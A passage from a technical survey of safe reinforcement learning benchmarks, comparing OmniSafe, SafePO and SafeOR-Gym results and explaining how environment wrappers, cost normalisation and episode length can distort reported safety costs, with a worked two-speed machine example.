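OmniSafe came last here but had the highest PPO return on four of the six Velocity tasks, so no library was best on every task. The developers don't give the training length for this comparison. Elsewhere on the same page, they report that OmniSafe's PPO has a return of 6,922 on the same task after 10 million steps, about double the figure in the table, so the comparison probably used shorter runs. It also covers only algorithms that ignore cost, which makes it a useful check on the shared foundations but not on how OmniSafe handles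 constraints.

For constrained methods, the best check is to put OmniSafe's results beside SafePO's. On PointGoal1, with a budget of 25 in both cases, they are:

| Method | SafePO return | SafePO cost | OmniSafe return | OmniSafe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.3 | 48.2 | 25.4 ± 5.4 | 55.7 ± 35.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 37.6 | 13.0 ± 7.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | 18.5 ± 3.8 | 23.0 ± 8.5 |
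| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | 20.5 ± 1.4 | 28.8 ± 7.8 |

The results agree closely, especially on return. The one large gap is in PPO-Lagrangian's cost, where OmniSafe's standard deviation of 35 suggests that a few bad runs or episodes heavily affect the average. With that much spread, the difference between 25.8 and a budget of 25 means very little.

The SafePO and OmniSafe results may not be fully independent, however. On the humanoid Velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 59.9 in SafePO and 59.6 in OmniSafe, where the standard deviation is 117. The returns, 6,552 and 6,551, are just as close. Two independent sets of runs with that much scatter would rarely produce such similar averages. The two tables may share some runs, or the libraries may share enough code and seeds to produce nearly the same ones. If so, the match on PointGoal1 partly comes from repeating the same experiment and is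 weaker evidence that an independent implementation would get the same scores.

### Similar robots, different harms

Gu, Shi and colleagues tested their method, ESPO, on two benchmarks that are easy to confuse. ESPO collects more experience when improving the reward and reducing the cost require conflicting changes to the policy, and less when they agree. The benchmarks were the Velocity tasks, run through OmniSafe, and Safety-MuJoCo, a newer collection that also uses simulated walkers and humanoids. The cost in the Velocity tasks is mainly for speeding, and Safety-MuJoCo adds a cost for poor "robot health".

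A walker that keeps to the speed limit but is unhealthy therefore incurs no cost in the first benchmark but does incur one in the second. The task names, SafetyWalker2dVelocity-v1 and SafetyWalker2d-v4, barely indicate this difference. SafetyWalker2d-v4 belongs to a different collection with a different cost, although the "v4" makes it look like a later release of the same task.

The cost budgets also differ. Gu and colleagues allow a cost of 40 on the Safety-MuJoCo walker and 1,400 on a task where a humanoid stands up. An episode there has 1,000 steps, so a limit of 1,400 would never bind if each step could cost at most 1. The cost on that task must therefore be on a different scale. On Safety-MuJoCo, the agents also ignore safety for the first 40 of 500 training rounds to encourage exploration, which would make the cost rate over all of training look worse than in a run that applies the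 limit from the start.

Comparisons within one benchmark are unaffected, but combining results from the two can mislead. ESPO beat CRPO and PCRPO on Safety-MuJoCo, and it beat PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and PCPO on the OmniSafe tasks. These results don't show whether CRPO is better than PPO-Lagrangian, because the two were not tested with the same cost.

Gu, Shi and colleagues took the settings for their OmniSafe baselines from OmniSafe itself, and say its developers had tuned them carefully. With published settings, nobody can accuse the inventors of a new method of deliberately tuning its rivals badly, and readers can look up exactly what ran. But the settings were chosen for particular conditions. OmniSafe's results are for a budget of 25, and the same settings may not suit a budget of 0.5 on Ant. Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the learning rate of the penalty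 weight. If it is too high, the cost oscillates, and if it is too low, training slows down. The comparison is also uneven, because the new method's settings were chosen with these tasks in view while the baselines kept OmniSafe's.

Published results can disagree about whether an algorithm is safe even when the experimental setups appear to match. Gu, Shi and colleagues report that CUP and PPO-Lagrangian struggled to stay safe on SafetyHopperVelocity-v1 with the usual cost budget of 25. In OmniSafe's own results, the final costs for these algorithms are 7.5 and 14.0, well within the budget. Both accounts could be right if the first describes the course of training and the second describes its end.

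### A 2026 method on eight of the tasks

Researchers still use Safety-Gymnasium to test new methods, including some that don't aim at its kind of budget. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, have no running total of cost. Instead, each unsafe step makes the rest of the episode count for less. For a step with cost c, they compute

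$$\alpha=e^{-\lambda c},\qquad \tilde r=\alpha r,\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma\alpha,$$

where λ sets the severity, and they train on the reduced reward and the reduced discount factor. With λ = 0.2, a step inside a hazard loses about 18 per cent of its own reward and 18 per cent of the value of everything after it. The simulator carries on as usual, and only the training signal changes.

This is a reasonable model of harm when each violation is bad in itself, but Safety-Gymnasium scores agents on their average total cost. Milosevic and colleagues show that the two criteria can give different results. Let G be the cost built up by some randomly chosen step. A constraint like the benchmark's limits the average of G, while their method depends on the average of e^(−λG). Suppose G is 100 in a tenth of cases under one policy and 500 in a tenth of cases under another, and zero otherwise. The average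 costs are 10 and 50, so only the first policy meets a budget of 25. But with λ = 0.2, the average of e^(−λG) is 0.90 for both, so the method treats them alike. This problem doesn't arise if G follows an exponential distribution with mean τ, because the average is then 1/(1 + λτ), which determines τ exactly.

The paper tests how much this matters in practice on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It compares two versions of its method with unconstrained training, CPO and three other constrained methods. Each is first checked against the benchmark's cost limit, and rewards are then compared among those that pass. The condition held best for Ant and HalfCheetah. On CarButton it failed, and one version of the method, with a fixed λ, either exceeded the limit or earned almost no reward. The paper deserves credit for predicting where the method would fit the benchmark and for reporting the cases where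 it didn't.

These experiments keep the suite's standard costs and limit, so readers can roughly compare the results with older ones. On the task labelled PointGoal, neither version met the limit after one million steps, but one did after three million, with a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3. OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian has almost the same return and cost on PointGoal1 after 10 million steps. The new method appears to need much less experience, but there is also a difference unrelated to safety, since both new versions reuse stored experience while TRPO learns only from fresh batches.

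Two choices make the results harder to interpret. Milosevic and colleagues convert the budget d into a threshold for each step by multiplying it by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step, whereas 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 is 0.025 per step. The two agree only at γ = 0.999. This again confuses discounted and undiscounted totals, but here it affects the training target rather than the final check against the limit. They also summarise all tasks and seeds by the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This keeps freak runs from distorting the summary, but each task supplies only an eighth of the scores, so a method could exceed the limit badly on one task in every run without affecting its average cost.

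### Other descendants of Safety Gym

Other suites besides Safety-Gymnasium also followed Safety Gym. Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) uses the Bullet physics engine instead of MuJoCo. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) praise the realism of its robots but note that it has few robot types, only navigation tasks and just four training methods. Their suite builds directly on Safety Gym and adds flying robots, robot arms and tasks such as chasing and defending. They also criticise Safety-Gymnasium for offering too few modern algorithms and too few robots and constraints in its locomotion tasks.

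GUARD's most useful idea for comparing methods is to build all eight of its algorithms on TRPO, with the same network and training procedure, so differences in their scores should come from how they handle cost. SafePO uses different base algorithms, so comparing its PPO-Lagrangian with CPO also compares PPO with TRPO. On PointGoal1, CPO's return is 20.5, compared with 12.5 for PPO-Lagrangian and 19.0 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which shares CPO's base. CPO also exceeds the cost budget on this task, while TRPO-Lagrangian stays within it.

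## SafeOR-Gym: connecting new environments to existing algorithms with wrappers

Almost every result so far comes from simulated robots. Researchers can test the same algorithms on tasks like running a warehouse or a power grid without rewriting the algorithms. A library such as OmniSafe can train an agent in any environment that has the right interface, and a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, can supply that interface. But a wrapper can also change the task, sometimes by accident, and then the new scores aren't fairly comparable with the old ones.

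### Five return values or six

Training software runs an environment through a function named `step`. The agent's action goes in, and the results come out in a fixed order:

```text
Gymnasium:         observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info
Safety-Gymnasium:  observation, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info
```

"Terminated" is true when the task itself has ended, and "truncated" is true when a step limit has stopped it. "Info" contains extra labelled data. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* has the cost as a separate third value, and OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment* lists the same six values in the same order. OmniSafe also converts them to tensors, the arrays that neural-network software uses.

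Other environments, such as the driving simulator MetaDrive, keep the five-value form and put the cost inside `info` (MetaDrive, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*). PowerZoo, a suite of power-grid tasks, has one wrapper for each form.

Mixing up the two forms can cause errors that are hard to spot. For example, a program that reads the third value as "terminated" would misread a Safety-Gymnasium task, where the third value is the cost. Python treats any non-zero number as true, so the program would end the episode as soon as the robot touched a hazard.

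Ji and colleagues supply converters that let a user turn a Safety-Gymnasium task into the five-value form, add ordinary Gymnasium wrappers and then turn it back. However, wrappers written for ordinary tasks may mishandle the cost. If a wrapper repeats each action for four steps, adds up the four rewards and passes on only the info from the last step, three of every four costs are lost. A robot that spends 100 steps in hazards then seems to spend about 25, which just meets the usual budget. The action-repeating wrapper in OmniSafe avoids this by adding up both rewards and costs.

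### A wrapper in about fifteen lines

The basic wrapper takes the cost out of info and returns it separately:

```python
class CostFromInfo:
    def __init__(self, env):
        self.env = env

    def reset(self, seed=None):
        return self.env.reset(seed=seed)

    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        if "cost" not in info:
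            raise KeyError("the environment reported no cost")
        cost = float(info["cost"])
        return obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info
```

The check for a missing cost is important because, if the wrapper filled in zero instead, a misspelt label would make every agent look perfectly safe.

OmniSafe's own class for Safety-Gymnasium accepts only continuous actions, which suit robot motors but not a power station that is either on or off. Anyone connecting such a task has to decide how to convert the continuous number into an on/off choice. The same policy would get different results with two wrappers that use different cut-off points.

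### Nine tasks from operations research

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) connects nine planning and scheduling tasks to OmniSafe. Two involve scheduling batches in a chemical plant, and another involves blending raw materials into products that must meet a specification. Three more cover managing stock in a supply chain, maintaining compressors, and scheduling production at a plant that separates air into gases. The last three cover switching electricity generators on and off, running batteries on a grid, and planning new power stations and lines.

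Earlier suites of this kind, such as OR-Gym and SustainGym, mostly subtract a penalty from the reward when an agent breaks a constraint. Methods like CPO need a separate cost, so they can't use these suites without changes. SafeOR-Gym builds its tasks as Gymnasium environments and adds a CMDP wrapper that passes the cost to OmniSafe separately from the reward.

One of the chemical-plant tasks, RTNEnv, shows how constraints become a cost. For each production task, the agent outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which the environment converts to a batch size:

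$$b^{\text{asked}}=\frac{a+1}{2}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})+V_{\min}.$$

The environment then corrects the request. It cuts the batch if there isn't enough material, and cancels it if the equipment is busy. The cost for the step is

$$C_t=C_t^{\text{low}}+C_t^{\text{high}}+C_t^{\text{equip}}+w\sum_i\big|b_i^{\text{run}}-b_i^{\text{asked}}\big|.$$

The first two terms count materials whose stock is below its minimum or above its maximum. The third counts tasks that run without their equipment. The last adds up the sizes of the corrections, weighted by a factor w that the designers set.

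This total mixes counts of broken rules with amounts of material. A cost of 25 could mean 25 separate violations or one oversized request, and changing the units of the batches would change the cost. In Safety Gym, by contrast, a cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. Ramanujam and colleagues nevertheless use 25 as a cut-off for acceptable cost when they pick the best algorithm on a task where the lowest cost is zero.

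The formula for batch size may also prevent any agent, however well trained, from reaching zero cost, depending on the minimum batch sizes in the case study. If the minimum is above zero, the agent cannot request that a task stay idle, because its smallest possible request is that minimum. Whenever the equipment is busy, the environment cancels the request and adds a cost for the difference.

The suite also treats similar failures differently from task to task. Ramanujam and colleagues put less serious failures in the reward and serious or physically impossible ones in the cost. Failing to meet demand reduces the reward in RTNEnv but adds to the cost in the compressor task. This may be justified because the compressor plant has no stock to fall back on, but it makes average costs across the suite hard to interpret.

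### What the algorithms achieved

The first version of the paper tests five algorithms. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are familiar from the robot suites. OnCRPO improves the reward while the agent is within budget and otherwise reduces the cost. P3O is PPO with an adjustable penalty. DDPG-Lagrangian adds a Lagrangian penalty to DDPG, which learns from stored experience. A later version of the paper adds three more algorithms.

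Most of the tasks are deterministic, so a conventional optimisation program can compute the best reward that obeys every constraint. That gives SafeOR-Gym something the robot suites lack, which is a known best score. Here it is beside the scores of two algorithms:

| Task | Best possible reward | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian cost | DDPG-Lagrangian reward | DDPG-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
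| Grid expansion | −268 | −352 | 0 | −19 | 689,140 |
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 | −4,858 | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | 19.9 | −1,701 | 11,676 |
| Generator switching | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.2 | −337,153 | 108 |
| Grid storage | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 | −118,704 | 120,440 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 | 0 | 32,763 |
| Chemical plant (RTNEnv) | 364 | −12.2 | 71 | −47.8 | 84 |
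| Chemical plant (STNEnv) | 364 | −11.3 | 71 | −10.4 | 84 |

Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as reasonably well solved if an algorithm gets within 35 per cent of the best reward with few violations. In the first version, at least one algorithm did this on the first four tasks in the table, and none did on the other four. SAC-Lagrangian, added later, achieved a reward of −68,691 on the storage task, within 27 per cent of the optimum, with a cost of 0.03.

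An agent that scores better than the constrained optimum has either broken the constraints or solved a different problem. On grid expansion, the best possible reward within the constraints is −268. The agent scored −19, but with a constraint cost of 689,140. P3O also beat the optimum on compressor maintenance, with a reward of −1,188 and a cost of 752.

The algorithms clearly failed on Blending. Five of the eight received almost no reward and still had costs between 180 and 270. SAC-Lagrangian received a reward of 524 out of a possible 1,800, but its cost was 33,597. The violation counts for individual constraints partly explain these results. CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian quickly stopped breaking the limits on stock, but they increasingly broke a rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. A single total cost can't show this shift from one kind of violation to another.

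Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the poor results on the chemical-plant tasks to whole-number decisions and constraints that link one period to the next. That is plausible, but CPO, OnCRPO, P3O and TRPO-Lagrangian all finished RTNEnv with a cost of exactly 71. The four costs may also match because no agent could avoid them, which the formula for batch size would allow.

A simple rule can outperform learned policies even on a solved task. On the inventory task, Ramanujam and colleagues tried a textbook rule that orders a fixed amount whenever stock falls to a set level. It achieved a reward of 10,949, within 3 per cent of the optimum, while the best learned policy achieved 7,599. They compare only rewards here, so a reader would still need the rule's constraint-violation cost before calling it safe.

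The scores are averages over ten evaluation episodes. In a deterministic environment those episodes are nearly identical, so their small spread is weak evidence of how a second training run would turn out. More runs would be feasible, because most took under five hours on a rented machine with one graphics card, and TRPO-Lagrangian took about seven minutes on RTNEnv.

The later version also compares algorithms by whether they are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well on both reward and violations and better on one. This avoids an arbitrary weighting of reward against cost, but it also classes DDPG-Lagrangian as efficient for grid expansion, despite its cost of 689,140. Ray and colleagues' ranking rule would place that policy below every policy that met the budget.

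### Which wrappers keep scores comparable

Gymnasium groups common wrappers by whether they transform actions, observations or rewards. That is useful to a programmer, but a reader of benchmark results needs to know what a wrapper does to the meaning of a score:

| Effect of the wrapper | Examples | Comparable with published scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Translates the interface | Moving the cost out of info; converting numbers to tensors | Yes |
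| Changes what the learner sees | Normalised observations, rewards or costs; rescaled actions | Yes, if the scores use the original reward and cost and the paper lists the wrapper as part of the method |
| Changes the problem | An added cost, a new step limit, a corrected action | No, unless the older methods run again with the same wrapper |

Rescaling actions is usually harmless. If a motor accepts values from −10 to 10, a wrapper can let the agent choose from −1 to 1 and multiply by ten. The same movements remain possible and produce the same reward and cost, although the agent may learn faster or slower.

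Some wrappers are harder to classify, such as the Gymnasium wrapper that adds the current time step to the observation. It leaves the task's rules unchanged but lets the agent behave differently near the end of an episode, which an agent can't do without knowing the time step. The scores are still in the same units, but anyone comparing them with those of older agents should mention the extra information.

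Repeating actions changes the problem, because the agent can no longer react at every step. The order of wrappers also matters. If each action lasts four steps and the time limit counts 1,000 of the agent's decisions, an episode can last 4,000 simulator steps. A robot that spends one step in forty inside a hazard then has a cost of 100 instead of 25.

A wrapper can also change the cost to help an agent learn. MASA, another library for constrained tasks, has one that replaces the cost c with

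$$c'_t=c_t+\gamma\,\Phi(q_{t+1})-\Phi(q_t),$$

where q tracks progress through a safety rule and Φ gives a number to each stage. Over an endless run with bounded Φ, the added terms cancel in the discounted total except for a constant, −Φ(q₀). They don't cancel in the undiscounted total that most benchmarks report. Suppose Φ stays at 10 for a whole episode and γ = 0.99. Each step then subtracts 0.1 from the cost, or 100 over 1,000 steps, and an agent with a true cost of 60 appears to have a cost of −40.

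Changes to episode length can also be hidden inside an algorithm. Two of the methods in OmniSafe's published results are "early terminated" versions of PPO and TRPO. On five of the eight navigation tasks, each has a mean cost of exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, probably because the episode stops when its cost reaches the budget of 25.

On PointGoal2, early-terminated TRPO has a return of 8.6 at that cost, compared with 4.6 at a cost of 26.0 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But if early-terminated TRPO's episodes stopped early and TRPO-Lagrangian had to complete all 1,000 steps, the two costs measure different things. A fair test would let both finish the episode. Stopping is a reasonable safety measure for a real robot that can stop safely, but then the benchmark should give every method the same option.

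### Errors that change the numbers

If a wrapper normalises rewards, researchers can mistakenly report the normalised return instead of the true one. Suppose a robot's true return is 12 and its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing each reward by the standard deviation gives a return of 30, which is higher than the 26.3 that PPO earned on PointGoal1 in SafePO. OmniSafe keeps the original reward and cost in `info` so that researchers can report them.

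With costs, the same mistake can make an unsafe agent look safe, because many normalisers also subtract the average. If one step in forty has a cost of 1, the average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.156, so the cost of each unsafe step becomes 6.2 and the cost of each safe step becomes −0.16. Over 1,000 steps, these add up to zero. An agent with 500 unsafe steps would also total zero once the normaliser had adjusted to it, so every agent would seem to meet the budget.

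OmniSafe's documentation warns users to load the saved observation normaliser when they evaluate a trained agent. Without it, the agent receives observations on a different scale from those in training and may behave quite differently. OmniSafe's observation wrapper is also meant to keep an unnormalised copy of each episode's last observation, but the code stores a second reference to the same array and then overwrites that array, so the saved observation is normalised too.

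Automatic resets can lose an episode's last observation. Many wrappers start a new episode as soon as the old one ends, and `step` then returns the old episode's last reward with the new episode's first observation. If the learner treats that observation as the result of the last action, it estimates the action's cost incorrectly. Suppose a step limit ends an episode while a robot is stuck in a hazard, with a cost of 1 for the last step and an expected future cost of 20. With γ = 0.99, the estimated cost should be 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. If the next episode begins in a safe place with an expected future cost of 2, the learner calculates 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.0 instead.

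The real last observation is usually in `info`, labelled `terminal_observation` in Gym and `final_observation` in OmniSafe. The reset wrapper in Gymnasium's source code instead returns the real last observation and waits until the next call to `step` to reset. That call ignores the agent's action and returns a reward of zero, so a 30-step episode takes 31 calls. Ji and colleagues' package requires exactly Gymnasium 0.26.3, and an environment written for another release may not reset the same way.

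OmniSafe itself may lose the last observation of an episode. For a single Safety-Gymnasium environment, its code enables both the environment's own automatic reset and OmniSafe's reset wrapper. If the environment's reset works as Gym's does, the wrapper receives the first observation of a new episode, stores it as the last observation of the old one and then resets again. Reading the code doesn't prove that this happens, but a test that runs past the end of an episode would show whether it does.

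Treating truncation as termination makes the learner underestimate future costs. Suppose a robot has an average cost of 0.025 per step, so that with γ = 0.99 its expected future cost is always about 2.5. When a step limit cuts the episode off, the learner should still count that future cost, because the danger would have continued. If the program treats the cut-off as a true ending, the estimate for the last step drops from 2.5 to 0.025. A robot that can't observe the time step then learns from conflicting cost estimates for the same situation.

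Older programs are prone to this mistake because they use a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending. Gymnasium's conversion function combines the two signals and sets a flag in `info` if only the time limit ended the episode, but the learner has to read that flag. The opposite mistake is possible in RTNEnv, where the planning period does end at the last step. Counting value beyond that step would credit the agent with sales that never happen.

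A step-limit wrapper can also hide the end of an episode. OmniSafe's version replaces the environment's truncation signal with its own. If the environment stops and resets after 1,000 steps but the wrapper's limit is 2,000, the algorithm receives two episodes as one. Two safe episodes with a cost of 20 each then look like one unsafe episode with a cost of 40.

Finally, a wrapper may add cost for an action that the environment never carried out. Suppose an agent in a chemical plant requests a batch of 80, but there is only enough material for 50, so the environment runs a batch of 50. This causes no harm, but if the correction counts towards the cost with a weight of 1, this step alone adds 30 and puts the agent over a budget of 25. Counting corrections as cost is a sensible way to teach an agent to make realistic requests, and SafeOR-Gym's formula does so openly. But a table that presents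 this cost as harm is misleading. Reporting it separately from the cost of the actions that actually ran would solve the problem.

### A replay test

A simple test catches most of these errors before any training:

1. Create two copies of the environment, one with the wrapper and one without, and start both with the same seed.
2. Feed both the same recorded sequence of actions, converted where the wrapper rescales them.
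3. At every step, compare the reward, the cost and both end signals.
4. Continue into a second episode, and include actions that break constraints or trigger corrections.

A wrapper that only translates the interface should produce the same values as the unwrapped environment, apart from tiny rounding differences that arise because OmniSafe converts numbers to a less precise format. If the wrapper normalises rewards or costs, the original values in `info` should match. If it changes the problem on purpose, the values should differ only where its designer intended, such as at the new step limit.

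The second episode is essential because an extra reset uses up random numbers, so the wrapped environment may start that episode with a different layout even though everything matched in the first. Comparing the observations as well would show the difference immediately.

The test can't show whether a wrapper makes learning easier, because the actions are fixed in advance. It also won't detect a mistake that both copies share, such as a cost function that leaves out a constraint.

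The optimisation program has already found the best plan for most SafeOR-Gym tasks, so a second replay could feed that plan to the wrapped environment as actions. If the environment returned the expected reward at zero cost, an agent could in principle find the same solution. If it returned a positive cost, or if no sequence of actions could express the plan, some of the failures in the table would come from the wrapper or the environment rather than the algorithms.

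### Two directions of comparison

SafeOR-Gym runs existing algorithms on new environments. This can show whether methods that work on robots also work elsewhere, and where they fail. Ramanujam and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian and OnCRPO did best on most of their tasks, while DDPG-Lagrangian consistently did badly. The ranking can help someone choose a method for a similar problem.

Explaining why an algorithm failed is harder. Its settings may suit 1,000-step robot episodes but not the six-period blending task, or the environment's costs may be poorly scaled. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned cost parameters may have kept agents from finding better rewards in the grid storage task. Comparing an agent's score with a known optimum or the score of a simple rule helps show how much reward was available.

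Running a new algorithm on existing environments tests whether it improves on earlier methods at a task that other people chose. Researchers can reuse earlier scores instead of rerunning those methods, provided that the wrappers don't change the task and the budget and training length match those used for the published scores. But the results can't show that the algorithm would work on other kinds of task, and its developers can keep adjusting it until it does well on a benchmark they already know.

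Published scores also depend on the code used to produce them, as OmniSafe's comparison of three PPO implementations showed. The sensible first step is therefore to run one of the published methods through the new wrapper and training code. If its score is far from the published one, the new algorithm's score can't be compared with the published scores either.

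## A worked example: one task with an adjustable time horizon

A wrapper can change a task's step limit with a single argument. Whether longer episodes make the task harder depends largely on the cost budget, as is easy to see in a task small enough to solve on paper. "Time horizon" also has three meanings in this field, and a change to one can be mistaken for a change to another.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

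- Episode length (H) is the number of steps before a limit cuts the episode off.
- Harm delay (k) is the number of steps between an action and the cost it causes. A robot that drives into a hazard incurs the cost at once, so k is 0. A machine that runs too hot may not break until hundreds of steps later.
- Look-ahead is how far into the future the agent takes rewards and costs into account. It depends on the discount factor γ and is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

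The benchmark designer chooses the episode length H, the person training the agent chooses the discount factor γ, and the task usually determines the harm delay k. If every harm is immediate, an episode of 2,000 steps may need no more foresight than one of 200. A short episode with a long harm delay can be much harder to learn from.

Harm delay also differs from the delays that control engineers usually study. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes observation delays, where the agent sees the system as it was some steps ago, and action delays, where the system carries out a command some steps late. With a harm delay, the agent sees the system as it is now and its action takes effect immediately, but the cost comes later. One of the survey's remedies, adding recent states and actions to the observation, still helps, because without them the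 agent may be unable to tell that a cost is on its way.

### A machine with two speeds

The following task is invented for illustration. At each of H steps, a machine runs either slowly or fast. A slow step earns a reward of 1 and never has a cost. A fast step earns a reward of 2, but with probability 0.05 it also has an immediate cost of 1. Nothing carries over from one step to the next.

If the machine runs fast for a share x of its steps, on average, then

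$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]=H(1+x),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]=0.05\,xH .$$

The return grows with x, so the best policy runs fast as often as the budget allows. The table gives the best share of fast steps under three kinds of budget, with the expected return in brackets.

| Episode length H | Fixed budget, d = 25 | Proportional budget, d = 0.025H | At most a 10% chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
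| 200 | 1 (400) | 0.5 (300) | 0.01 (202) |
| 500 | 1 (1,000) | 0.5 (750) | 0.004 (502) |
| 1,000 | 0.5 (1,500) | 0.5 (1,500) | 0.002 (1,002) |
| 2,000 | 0.25 (2,500) | 0.5 (3,000) | 0.001 (2,002) |

**A fixed budget.** The constraint 0.05xH ≤ 25 gives x ≤ 500/H, so the budget allows 500 fast steps per episode. Running fast throughout incurs a cost of 10 in a 200-step episode and exactly 25 in a 500-step episode. The budget therefore doesn't affect the best policy until episodes are longer than 500 steps, and a method that ignored cost would get a perfect score at the two shorter lengths.

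This sweep shows how much a machine must slow down for a longer job when the total budget is fixed, as when a factory can tolerate 25 faults per order regardless of the order's size. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the budget per step shrinks as episodes lengthen. A machine with 2,000 steps and a budget of 25 has the same best share as one with 1,000 steps and a budget of 12.5. Reward per step falls from 2 to 1.25 because of this stricter budget. The fall isn't evidence that long tasks are harder, since every step is identical and longer episodes require no more planning.

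With a **proportional budget**, the constraint is 0.05xH ≤ 0.025H, so H cancels and the best share of fast steps is x = 0.5 at every episode length. This sweep tests how an agent handles longer episodes when the safety standard per step stays the same. Because the correct share is constant for this machine, the task is a useful check on training code. If a trained agent's share drifts as H grows, the cause must be how it learned.

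The budget is still looser in one respect for short episodes, because their costs vary more relative to it. When the machine runs fast for half its steps, its cost over 200 steps averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Over 2,000 steps, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.9. Episodes that go 40 per cent over budget are therefore fairly common at 200 steps and very rare at 2,000.

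**A limit on any harm at all.** With n fast steps, the chance of no harm is 0.95ⁿ, so the rule requires

$$0.95^{\,n}\ge 0.9\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\le\frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.95}\approx 2.05 .$$

Two fast steps carry a 9.75 per cent chance of harm, and a third would raise it to 14.3 per cent. The number of fast steps doesn't depend on H. This sweep is about how much risk a whole episode can contain, and it suits a job that a single harm would ruin.

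The limit of two fast steps assumes that the agent plans the same number for every episode. The rule depends only on whether any harm occurred, so an agent could take its two fast steps and, if one of them caused harm, run fast for the rest of the episode. The chance of any harm would still be 9.75 per cent, but a harmed episode of 2,000 steps would contain about 100 harms. An agent needs some record of past harm to do this, and a designer who gives it one should also limit the expected total harm. The other two budgets don't have this loophole, because each fast step adds 0.05 to the expected cost whatever happened earlier.

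### All three budgets are in use

Papers rarely specify which of these questions they address. *SCPO* (2023) sets a cost limit of 25 on two tasks where a ball rolls around, with episodes of at most 250 steps. Over a full episode, that allows an average cost of 0.1 per step, four times what the same limit allows in Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes.

*Safe CoR* (2024) uses thresholds of 0.025 for Safety Gym's Goal task and 0.02 for Button. These are presumably per-step limits. If so, 0.025 is equivalent to the usual limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, and it would not need rescaling if the episode length changed. A reader who mistook it for an episode total would think the limit was 1,000 times stricter than it is.

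*SB-TRPO* (2025) comes closest to the limit on any harm. It tests methods on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of zero, which would forbid every fast step on the two-speed machine. It also reports each method's safety probability and flags those below 50 per cent in its results table. If safety probability means the share of episodes without harm, a 50 per cent standard would allow the machine 13 fast steps, again regardless of episode length.

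### One budget, four episode lengths in CRAX

The machine example uses CRAX's four episode lengths. Tomilin and colleagues keep the budget at 25 for all CRAX tasks, so the allowance per step falls from 0.125 in the shortest episodes to 0.0125 in the longest. The last column of the table gives the cost of plain PPO at the easiest of each task's three levels.

| Task | Episode length | Allowance per step | Simulated seconds | Allowance per second | PPO's cost |
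|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 0.125 | 4 | 6.3 | 84.8 |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 0.05 | 25 | 1.0 | 59.5 |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 0.025 | 8 | 3.1 | 100.4 |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 0.025 | 8 | 3.1 | 45.0 |
| Humanoid Height | 1,000 | 0.025 | 15 | 1.7 | 20.2 |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 16 | 1.6 | 227.7 |
| Walker Pathway | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 16 | 1.6 | 15.0 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 30 | 0.8 | 1,153.0 |

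Even the allowance per step is hard to compare between tasks, because steps differ in length. The six-legged robot in Spider Lift acts every 0.05 seconds and the Point robot every 0.008. So although Spider Lift's allowance per step is twice Point Goal's, it allows only a third as much per second.

The robots, the tasks and the scale of the costs in this table all change along with episode length, so the table can't isolate the effect of length. The machine's budget stopped mattering when episodes were short, but in CRAX the two tasks where PPO stays within the budget have 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and PPO exceeds the budget more than threefold on the 200-step task. Some robots also end the episode early by falling over, which makes the allowance per step actually taken higher than the table indicates.

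For a single task, a simple estimate shows roughly where a fixed budget starts to bind. Divide the budget by the cost per step of an agent that ignores it:

$$H^{*}=\frac{d}{\text{unconstrained cost per step}} .$$

For the machine this is 25/0.05 = 500 steps. If cost builds up evenly over the episode, it is about 250 steps for Point Goal and about 3,300 for Walker Pathway. The estimate depends on which unconstrained agent is used. On Humanoid Height, unconstrained PPO stays within the budget, but Tomilin and colleagues found that SAC, a method that learns from stored experience, exceeded it.

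Changing the budget d while keeping the episode length fixed isolates the effect of strictness. Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPO-Lagrangian at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. In the machine example, raising or lowering the budget by the same amount changes reward equally, because each unit of budget allows 20 fast steps.

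### The same budgets with discounting

Discounting changes all of these results. A machine that always runs fast has a discounted expected cost of

$$0.05\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t=0.05\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

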